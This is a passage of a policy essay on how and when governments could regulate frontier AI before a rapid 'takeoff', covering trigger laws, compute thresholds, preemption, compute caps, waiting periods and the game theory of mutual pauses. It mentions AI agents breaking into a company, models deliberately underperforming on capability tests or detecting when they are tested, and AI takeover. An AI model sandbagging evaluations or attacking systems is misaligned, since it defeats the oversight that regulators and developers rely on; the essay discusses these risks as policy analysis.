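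Wiblin doesn't think all this would be enough. He wants a slowdown while AI is around human level, but he sees no two-thirds majority for one in Congress. A slowdown would require Trump to change his mind or Congress to override him, and Wiblin guesses that either would take another demonstration at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the veto, arguing that it will block heavy-handed regulation and leave room for narrow laws. Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries most about giving a president wide power to shut a model down, because a president could use it against a company whose models produce output he dislikes. It wants a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge, and admits that these protections could slow the response to a real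 emergency. Such a delay matters when the deadline is counted in months, but the danger of misuse is also real. The June export controls drew a lawsuit and questions from both parties about their legal basis.

### Two ways to read 2026

A pessimist can point out that Congress passed no law to regulate frontier AI in 2026, despite widespread alarm. That year, AI agents attacked another company, an insider resigned in protest, and the heads of the industry asked for limits on themselves. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. If this much alarm wasn't enough to produce a law, a forecast that relies on alarm has to assume a much bigger shock, and should include a substantial chance that no such shock comes in time.

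An optimist can answer that the alarms came at the worst point in the calendar, when the House was about to leave and an election was seven weeks away. Democrats had good reason to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Congress now has several bills and a majority that wants to act on them. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that public interest and the new state laws had made her more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago.

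The optimist is probably right that the path to a law is shorter, but the alarms are only part of the reason. The FRONTIER Act was drafted before the break-in, and Thune and Klobuchar's bill is three years old. The alarms brought new attention and some new sponsors to old proposals. Voters then changed the majority, for many reasons besides AI. The President can still veto a bill, and the pessimist's case rests mostly on that.

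Events in 2027 should help decide between them. Ordinary federal statutes typically take 14 to 22 months to become law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July 2026, so at that pace a version of it would become law between September 2027 and May 2028. A strong law before September 2027 would suggest that the alarms had sped up legislation. If the new Congress passes only chip controls and protection from electricity bills, the alarm will have produced laws that do little about takeoff.

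### When the shock comes too late

Governments that wait for a bigger shock may have less time to act before takeoff, because the most convincing evidence that AI is dangerous will probably come from more capable AI. The Hugging Face break-in was easy to dismiss partly because it came early. The models were running in a test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

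As an invented example, suppose that 55 senators would support a strict rule two years before takeoff, 60 one year before, and 67 only six months before. Suppose also that the House agrees, that a frightened Congress passes the law in two weeks, and that the rule takes 15 months to implement. If the president is willing to sign, the Senate needs 60 votes, so the law passes 11.5 months before takeoff and takes effect 3.5 months after takeoff begins. If the president vetoes it, the Senate needs 67 votes, and the law takes effect 9.5 months after takeoff begins. The example shows why a very fast vote isn't enough. With a hostile president, only a rule that takes less than 5.5 months to implement would be in force before takeoff.

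That rules out most of what Congress is considering. Emergency orders could work within days, while licensed assessors would probably take more than two years to put in place. People who expect a late shock should therefore put more effort into measures that need little set-up, and into doing the set-up before the shock.

Wiblin similarly wants people to draft good legislation now. He expects that after a severe enough disaster, many of the legislators involved will know little about AI, and the public will be angry enough to see harm to AI companies as a reason to support a bill. He thinks the slogan will be "ban superintelligence". Much would then depend on how a bill defined the word. A summary of Sanders and Casar's proposal defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which could cover AI well short of what most researchers mean by it.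 Rand Paul's question about whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription software raises a similar drafting problem. A committee could settle both problems if it had a month without a crisis, but it probably couldn't do so in the week after a disaster.

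## The risk of legislating too early, and laws that wait for a trigger

Before a regulatory window opens, legislators may know too little about a technology to write a useful rule. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When smog and road deaths became the bigger worry, people had already built towns around the car.

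Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. That applies to laws too, because companies and regulators build their routines around a law and then resist changing it. Takeoff makes waiting riskier than it was with cars, because a town can be rebuilt at great expense, but a new rule won't work after the last useful moment.

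### How a threshold ages

Most laws on advanced AI apply only above a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value. The usual quantity is the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10^26.

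Training compute was a reasonable guide to what a model could do until developers found ways to improve answers by spending more computing power at run time. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute

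A model trained with 10^24 operations uses a hundredth of the training compute that would make the FRONTIER Act apply to it. If it spends 10,000 times the usual computing power on each answer, those four extra orders of magnitude count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It then performs about as well as a model trained with 10^27 operations, which is well above the Act's threshold.

This has limits. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of extra computing power, though developers keep finding better ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) adds that heavy run-time use makes every answer more expensive, and recommends counting the excess towards the training total. Ord objects that a regulator would then have to monitor how people use a model as well as how a company built it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) would keep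 training thresholds as a first filter, but finds that none of the main American, European and British thresholds counts run-time compute.

The expense probably wouldn't deter a company that wanted to automate its own research, since it could limit the heavy spending to a few valuable problems. The leading companies are likely to exceed the training thresholds anyway, so the loophole matters more for a company slightly behind them.

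Thresholds based on money can become outdated even faster. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning model. They would let an agency set and update the definition, so that changing it wouldn't require a new statute. But earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. Startups would lose that assurance if an agency could change the threshold.

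### What the models of waiting recommend

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model of how fast to adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

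extra output now > chance that a disaster is coming × rate at which it would arrive × chance of getting stuck × loss if stuck

In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector that has adopted the new technology has a 50% chance of getting stuck with it. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 13%, and after 20 years to about 8%. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

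A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little of the growth still to come. In the version they published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman state this result for cases where the damage would be large.

This is an argument for learning before adopting a technology, which is very different from learning before regulating it. Companies in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes, or a temporary ban in the sectors where the technology could do the most harm. The government restricts first, then relaxes the restriction as the evidence improves. But their argument also gives legislators a reason to learn before imposing a restriction that would be hard to remove.

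The model fits takeoff poorly in other ways. It allows decades for learning, and it assumes that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. It is also about use across the economy, while a takeoff could begin inside one company before other sectors had adopted anything.

Game theory gives a more direct warning about badly timed rules. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises simulations of 100 teams racing to dominate a field with AI. A team can take safety precautions, skip them, or take them only while its rivals do. Precautions cost money and slow a team down. If skipping them makes a team *s* times as fast, regulation helps when the risk of disaster, *p*, falls within this range:

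1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, the range is 50% to 83%. Above 83%, teams take precautions without being told to. Below 50%, teams do better as a group by taking the risk, so a rule against it holds back useful innovation. In short races, though, teams that skip precautions win unless they are regulated.

A rule that allowed a 49% risk of disaster would be absurd for takeoff. The figure is so high because the model seems to include only what happens to the racing teams. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, regulation would be worthwhile at a far lower risk.

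Han's stronger point is that a regulator needs to know how long the race will last and how risky it is, and nobody has that data early on. Han suggests letting companies choose whether to sign a safety agreement, then punishing only those that sign and break it. Companies signed September's White House accord, but it has no punishments for breaking it.

### The case for restraint

Dean Ball makes probably the strongest case against legislating to a deadline. Ball was the main staff writer on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, so he has an interest in the outcome. He worries about where AI is heading, but he told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was getting locked into "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world people wanted to avoid.

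In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposes a federal law that would require companies to disclose their practices without regulating AI development itself. Developers that spend enough on research would have to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. Those with enough users would have to publish how they intend their models to behave. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing liability law. For three years, states could not pass new AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

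The spending test is well suited to takeoff because it would cover Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers might not apply to such a company, because a developer must also have $50 million in revenue.

Ball has also argued that delays are expensive. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he explains that a new model earns good margins only for the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay leaves a company less time to recover its costs. A rule written for a takeoff that never comes would impose that cost for nothing. It could also protect the largest companies, because a $5 million audit is trivial for a developer that spends $10 billion but would take a tenth of a startup's $50 million budget. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would exempt that startup, which weakens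 this objection to the Act.

Laws aren't always hard to change, however. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements." The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules. Both cases could reassure Ball somewhat, since legislators did correct rules they had come to dislike. But people who want a strong law in place years before takeoff have reason to worry that it won't survive until then.

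### When a weak federal law blocks stronger state laws

Like Ball, many supporters of regulation fear that Congress will lock in a bad rule, but they worry that the rule will be too weak. Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have preempted such laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

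That month 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the freeze (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). One of the Republicans, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A freeze that began in July 2027 would last until July 2030. The illustrative forecaster from earlier gives takeoff at least an 80% chance of beginning by then, so the freeze would cover most of the period in which a state law could help.

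States are also quicker than Congress, which enacted only 27 laws in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note. Congress would probably take years to repeal a mistaken freeze or fill the gap it left. Winter and Bullock want Congress to settle a federal rule on a subject before it overrides state rules there.

The industry responds that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent requirements hurt small businesses most. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

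Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may produce a compromise. Under the outline she released on 19 November, the Act would set a federal "floor" and leave more protective state laws in place. She hasn't released the full text, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective. If companies could dispute that in court for every law, a state rule might be suspended during the crucial months.

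### What it costs to wait

Ball would rely on courts to deal with harm after it happens. That works for a faulty product, because a court can order compensation, but no court could undo an AI takeover. Waiting would also do less to keep the US ahead of China than its supporters suggest. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries that drop safety rules to win a race get only a brief lead, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

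A simple comparison shows what the two sides have to disagree about. Suppose a legislature must either pass a rule now or do without one. With probability *p*, a dangerous takeoff comes before any later rule could work. In that case the early rule has a chance *q* of preventing a loss *L*. If no such takeoff comes, the rule wastes an amount *C* in lost growth and delayed inventions. Passing it is worthwhile when:

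p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

The table gives the lowest probability of a dangerous takeoff that would justify the rule.

| Loss from takeoff, compared with the cost of a needless rule | Rule certain to work | Rule has a 50% chance of working | Rule has a 10% chance of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Someone who thinks takeoff could be irreversible will choose the bottom row, where even a doubtful rule is worth passing at a 9% risk. But a rule that makes the loss more likely isn't worth passing at any value of *p*, however large the loss. A weak federal law would do this if it displaced a better state one.

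The harm from a needless rule also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a rule does one unit of harm a year if it proves needless, but is certain to prevent 40 units of harm if takeoff happens. If the legislature would repeal a needless rule after two years, the rule is worth passing once the risk of takeoff reaches about 5%. If it would stay in force for 20 years, the risk has to reach 33%. An expiry date can therefore make a rule much more acceptable to people who think takeoff is unlikely.

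Some harms from regulation are irreversible too. If regulation delays a cure, repealing it later doesn't help the patients who have already died. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so they don't accept that the possible losses from AI are automatically larger than the possible benefits.

Legislators can also wait a year and decide then. For the illustrative forecaster, moving a rule's start from July 2028 to July 2029 lowers the chance that it precedes takeoff from 47.5% to 27.5%. To justify waiting, legislators would have to learn enough during the year to make up for that 20-point drop.

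### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is meant to avoid this choice. They propose that governments hold off on restrictions but spend heavily on the ability to impose them competently later. Companies would report test results and security measures to the government, and whistleblowers could safely report dangers even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would pay enough to hire experts, and could keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.

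These measures cost companies very little. Under a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock think almost any amount is justified, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of proving useless.

They take seriously the objection that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them, so they don't recommend wider emergency powers. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a case in which the government seems to have abused the powers it has. This caution is sensible, but a well-informed agency with no authority to slow anyone down would still have to ask Congress for a law, and ordinary federal laws take 14 to 22 months. Expertise shortens the time needed to implement a law much more than the time needed to pass one.

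The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, applies a similar approach to automated AI research. IFP wants policies that are worth having even if the risks turn out to be small. It would give CAISI, the federal testing body, at least $84 million a year and place some CAISI staff inside the leading companies. CAISI would also write guidelines setting the maximum acceptable risk from automated research. If a company exceeded that level, the government would consider steering the company's staff and computing power towards safety research or wider use of existing AI.

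IFP argues that thresholds could help people who disagree about takeoff agree on a policy. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up research tenfold loses nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if it does. But exceeding an IFP threshold leads only to "consideration" of a response, and IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to one in advance. In a fast takeoff, considering a response could take up much of the time available.

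### A trigger, worked through

Congress could close that gap with a law that grants a power now but activates it only when AI reaches a measured capability. The President can't easily do this alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 authorises no mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, contains part of a trigger. As quoted by IFP, it would require companies to report an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The only consequence would be a report, and a company could argue for months about what "materially" means. Anthropic's 2025 safety framework set a more precise threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not indicating how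 Anthropic would measure that acceleration.

Suppose instead that Congress tells CAISI to measure, every three months, how much AI speeds up progress at each leading developer. If AI alone makes a developer's progress at least twice as fast, that developer may use only models at least nine months old for its research, as in the AI Futures Project's age limit. The restriction ends after six months unless a new measurement renews it. Congress would write the threshold and the restriction into the statute, because the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies decide such large questions. CAISI would choose the measurement method and could update it.

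METR's visit to Anthropic shows how hard it would be to apply this threshold. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone would put the company just below the threshold of 2 in October 2026, but METR's range was so wide that the true figure could easily have been above 2. The law would have to specify which figure counts. If the whole range had to be above 2, the central estimate might have to reach about 2.5 to trigger the law.

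The trigger could also come too late. If a company crossed the threshold just after one measurement, the next might not start for three months. That measurement could take three months, a challenge by the company another month, and putting the age limit into practice three more, for a total delay of ten months. Suppose the speed that AI adds doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding. Over the ten months, the added speed would grow from one to four times the company's original speed, so a rule meant to apply at twice the original speed would first take effect at five times that speed.

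Congress could lower the threshold to compensate. For the rule to bind when progress reached twice its original speed, the trigger would have to operate at only 1.25 times. If the measurement were as uncertain as METR's, CAISI could barely distinguish that from no speed-up. Faster measurement would work better. With staff already inside the company and the age limit tested in advance, the delay might fall from ten months to five, and the rule would bind at three times the original speed.

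A company that expects a restriction will also want a low score. It could make its models do badly on tests, or divide the work among several models so that none looks exceptional. Measuring the whole company's progress would solve the problem of divided work, but not of deliberate failure. Models might also score low without the company intending it, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

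*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests basing legal duties on how a company uses a system, such as whether it relies on the system's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. These facts are harder to hide than a test score. A law could take effect when any one of several such signs appears, but this would cause more false alarms. If three independent signs each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 27%. That may be tolerable for a restriction that lapses in six months, but not for a permanent one.

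Waiting for actual damage would avoid most false alarms but miss serious warnings. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in September, kept California's thresholds of roughly 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Mowshowitz objects that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met them. The draft would also require the Commerce Department to ask a court before stopping a model, and to support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz would have the government stop the model first and let the company challenge the decision afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone.

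Congress would also have to decide what happens when there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold. A company gains by handing over its records slowly if the restriction applies only after CAISI proves a crossing, but has a reason to cooperate if the restriction applies whenever it withholds records. CAISI would then need enough staff to read the records promptly, or a company that had handed over everything could still be restricted because of the government's delay.

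## Slowing development to gain time

The deadlines so far depend on forecasts that assume nobody slows AI development. If a government or a company does slow it, takeoff comes later, and a law that would have come too late may take effect in time. A quick, crude measure can therefore be worth adopting even if it only gains time to prepare a better one.

The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a temporary pause, then moving to rules that take longer to set up. As a first step, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that from January 2027, companies could use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. The company in their example uses 64%. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set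 up something more durable, such as Plan A's agreement with China or an indefinite stop.

Cutting from 64% to 15% removes more than three-quarters of the computing power, but research slows by less than that because extra chips bring diminishing returns. If quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, the cap roughly halves the speed. A takeoff that was a year away is then delayed by a year, and one that was three months away by only three months.

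The illustrative forecaster from earlier sees a 47.5% chance that a rule binding from July 2028 would precede takeoff. If a cap halved the speed of progress from January 2027, that chance would rise to 70%. A cap from July 2027 would raise it to 60%, and one from January 2028 to about 54%. A crude measure like this cap has to come early to help much, so it can't depend on passing an ordinary law. Companies would have to adopt it voluntarily, or a government would have to impose it using powers it already has.

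An extra year is also short compared with the 33 months that the earlier examples allowed for passing and implementing a law, or the four to six years that international agreements typically take. It would help most with a bill already well advanced.

### How long the United States could hold back

The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models (distillation) and by using algorithms that Americans discovered, so a stop would leave them with less and less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow the American companies so closely.

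The economist Li Gan has turned this into a formula. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and by closing a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The second part shrinks as the gap does, so the last stretch is slow. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / share of the gap closed each month

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, about 80% of its progress must be coming from copying. That share is 58% if the lead is eight months and 94% if it is four months. Nobody has measured it directly. Chinese companies would catch up sooner if they depend less on American ones than the forecasters think.

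On these estimates, slowing domestic development can gain at most about a year unless China also slows down. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, because the country catching up would stop too.

Many people think the United States can't spare even the year. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts." One reply is that the United States has a bigger advantage in chips than in time. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that it has nine times China's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours estimates 16 times. Parrack argues that this advantage will matter more as AI improves, because the country with more chips can then run more AI researchers.

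With nine times China's computing power, American companies under a 15% cap would still have 1.35 times as much for improving their models as China would have if it used all its chips for that. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter minimum shares, which leave only 5%, they would have less than half as much as China. This comparison exaggerates the danger because Chinese companies also need chips to serve customers, but it leaves out the advantage China could gain by pooling its chips while American companies compete, an objection that Parrack considers.

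ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead over China but probably not eliminate it. This is partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up a large share of its chips slows a company less than one might expect. For the same reason, limiting computing power would also delay takeoff less. Withholding finished models from the public would protect the lead better, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy. But it wouldn't delay takeoff, because companies could keep using those models for their own research.

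If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again. That option makes a domestic slowdown less risky, but it also means the slowdown could end just as AI was becoming most dangerous.

### What a monthly risk limit adds up to

A longer takeoff gives AI more months in which to go wrong, so the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month for each of three companies meets its 40% target only if takeoff stays short. If every company runs exactly at the limit, and their risks are independent:

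total risk = 1 − (1 − monthly risk)^(companies × months)

| Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% a month each | Monthly limit needed for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 46 months | 75% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 97% | 0.14% |

The group's 75% risk for a full-speed takeoff equals about 2.5% a month for each company, so 1% a month is a large improvement. But if the rules also stretched takeoff to 46 months, the total risk would again be 75%. A regulator that expects its rules to lengthen takeoff therefore has to set the limit below 1% from the start.

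The table probably overstates the total somewhat. The AI Futures Project expects the early stages of takeoff to be less dangerous than the later ones, so companies might spend many months well below the limit. It would set the limit above 1% for this reason, which partly offsets the overstatement.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five elements for a federal law. The first three are risk assessments by the companies, mandatory outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days after a company develops a much more capable model, it couldn't use that model to help improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The fifth would slow the most advanced development more directly by blocking models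 above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei still opposes a full pause. He thinks that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that companies can build advanced AI safely.

Anthropic also announced two voluntary steps. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and it has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then.

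*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay imposed | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run | 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting before each new model helps with AI research | 14 days | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
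| The same wait, as proposed for the law | 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |

The six-week delay gains so little because research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff can keep testing new methods with the models they already have and apply what they discover to the January run. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model, and the old one is nearly as useful. If research ran about 6% slower for six weeks, it would lose two and a half days of progress. Lifland thinks the forecasting model underestimates the time gained, but only slightly.

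A waiting period works better because it applies again to every new model. But the delays don't fully add up, because developers can keep using the previous model for research during each wait. Suppose the speed that AI adds to research doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding. With a two-month wait, the model in use adds about 76% as much speed as the newest one. If the newest model would double the pace of research, the wait slows progress by 12%. If it would make research 20 times as fast, the wait slows progress by 23%. A nine-month wait would slow progress by 36% in the first case and 68% in the second.

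The effect of a waiting period grows as takeoff proceeds, while a cap on computing power slows research from the first day. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine the two.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. This supports Lifland's arithmetic, but a mistake in the shared model would affect both results. In September Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed wait would gain far less time.

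The wait might gain even less time in practice. Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid much of the wait by improving its models in small steps.

The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the lower speed to 85 km/h.

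*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial." He is comparing it with the gap between the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still barely change the date on which somebody builds dangerous AI.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

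Another objection to slowing down is that progress could jump when the limits end. Factories keep making chips during a pause, and the AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed.

Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how much time a pause would gain. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A takeoff that would have lasted 18 months lasts about 11 if it starts after a one-year pause, and about six and a half after a two-year pause. If companies restart at full speed, the one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months. Governments also have less time to react once takeoff begins.

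The remedy is to keep some limits in place after the pause. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), calculates how slowly a company would have to restart. A company that normally uses half its computing power to improve its models would need only an eighth after a one-year pause to follow the original 18-month path exactly a year late. It could use the rest for safety research or serving customers.

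Slowing development gains time only if somebody can still enforce the limit. If an agreement between countries breaks down in a dispute, nobody is left to enforce it, so Plan A would let each country destroy the other's chips. The AI Futures Project worries less about a slowdown within one country, because it would end sooner and leave less time for chips to accumulate.

If a rule blocked training, better algorithms would also accumulate, and researchers could apply them all at once when the rule ended. For this reason, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes restricting the use of a new model inside the company but letting training continue.

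### How long a mutual pause could last

The build-up of chips also makes a mutual pause harder to maintain. In Gan's example, two countries stop improving their AI while one is six months ahead. The gap stays the same, but the follower has more chips every month. The later it starts a secret programme, the faster it will catch up, and the less time the leader will have to discover the programme and respond.

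Whether the agreement survives depends on what each country stands to gain. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5 for each country, a race 1.0, and a secret advance that the other country doesn't answer 3.2. Inspectors discover secret programmes at a rate of *m* a month, so over a catch-up time of *w* months the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they discover one in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

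*m* × *w* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation yields only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Inspection rate (*m*) needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

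From month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.9 months, the burden of inspecting often enough to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of cooperating. Plan A's pause in the late 2030s is supposed to last five years, or 60 months.

The date is very sensitive to some of the inputs. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause that Gan considers. If they cost twice as much, the agreement can't start. The limit falls to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, or if there is a two-month delay in restarting after a discovery. If the follower has as many chips as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the beginning, and no agreement works at the original inspection cost. Doubling the length of takeoff hardly changes the date.

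An agreement can also last longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and can check that it happens. Cooperation then becomes safer and more valuable, and the limit moves to month 25.5. Plan A's joint control of new chips might help more. Gan assumes computing power keeps growing whatever the countries agree, but slower growth would leave more time to respond.

The model's payoffs are invented and no data exist to replace them, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The model also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival overtakes it, even though the leader in the example would still reach TED-AI first after restarting. At the minimum inspection rate that makes cheating unattractive, a country that tried a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time.

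Governments' beliefs about how dangerous AI is could matter as much as the chips. With the AI Futures Project's 75% risk for a full-speed takeoff, the leader would at first find a race so dangerous that it would rather let the follower win than restart. Its threat to respond becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. With a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement lasts almost no time at the original inspection cost.

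### Keeping a risk limit and a deadline together

A government that slows down alone has to make two promises, to keep monthly risk low and not to fall so far behind schedule that a rival catches up. Gan's second model examines whether it can keep both. A developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, which builds up a stock of knowledge:

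monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

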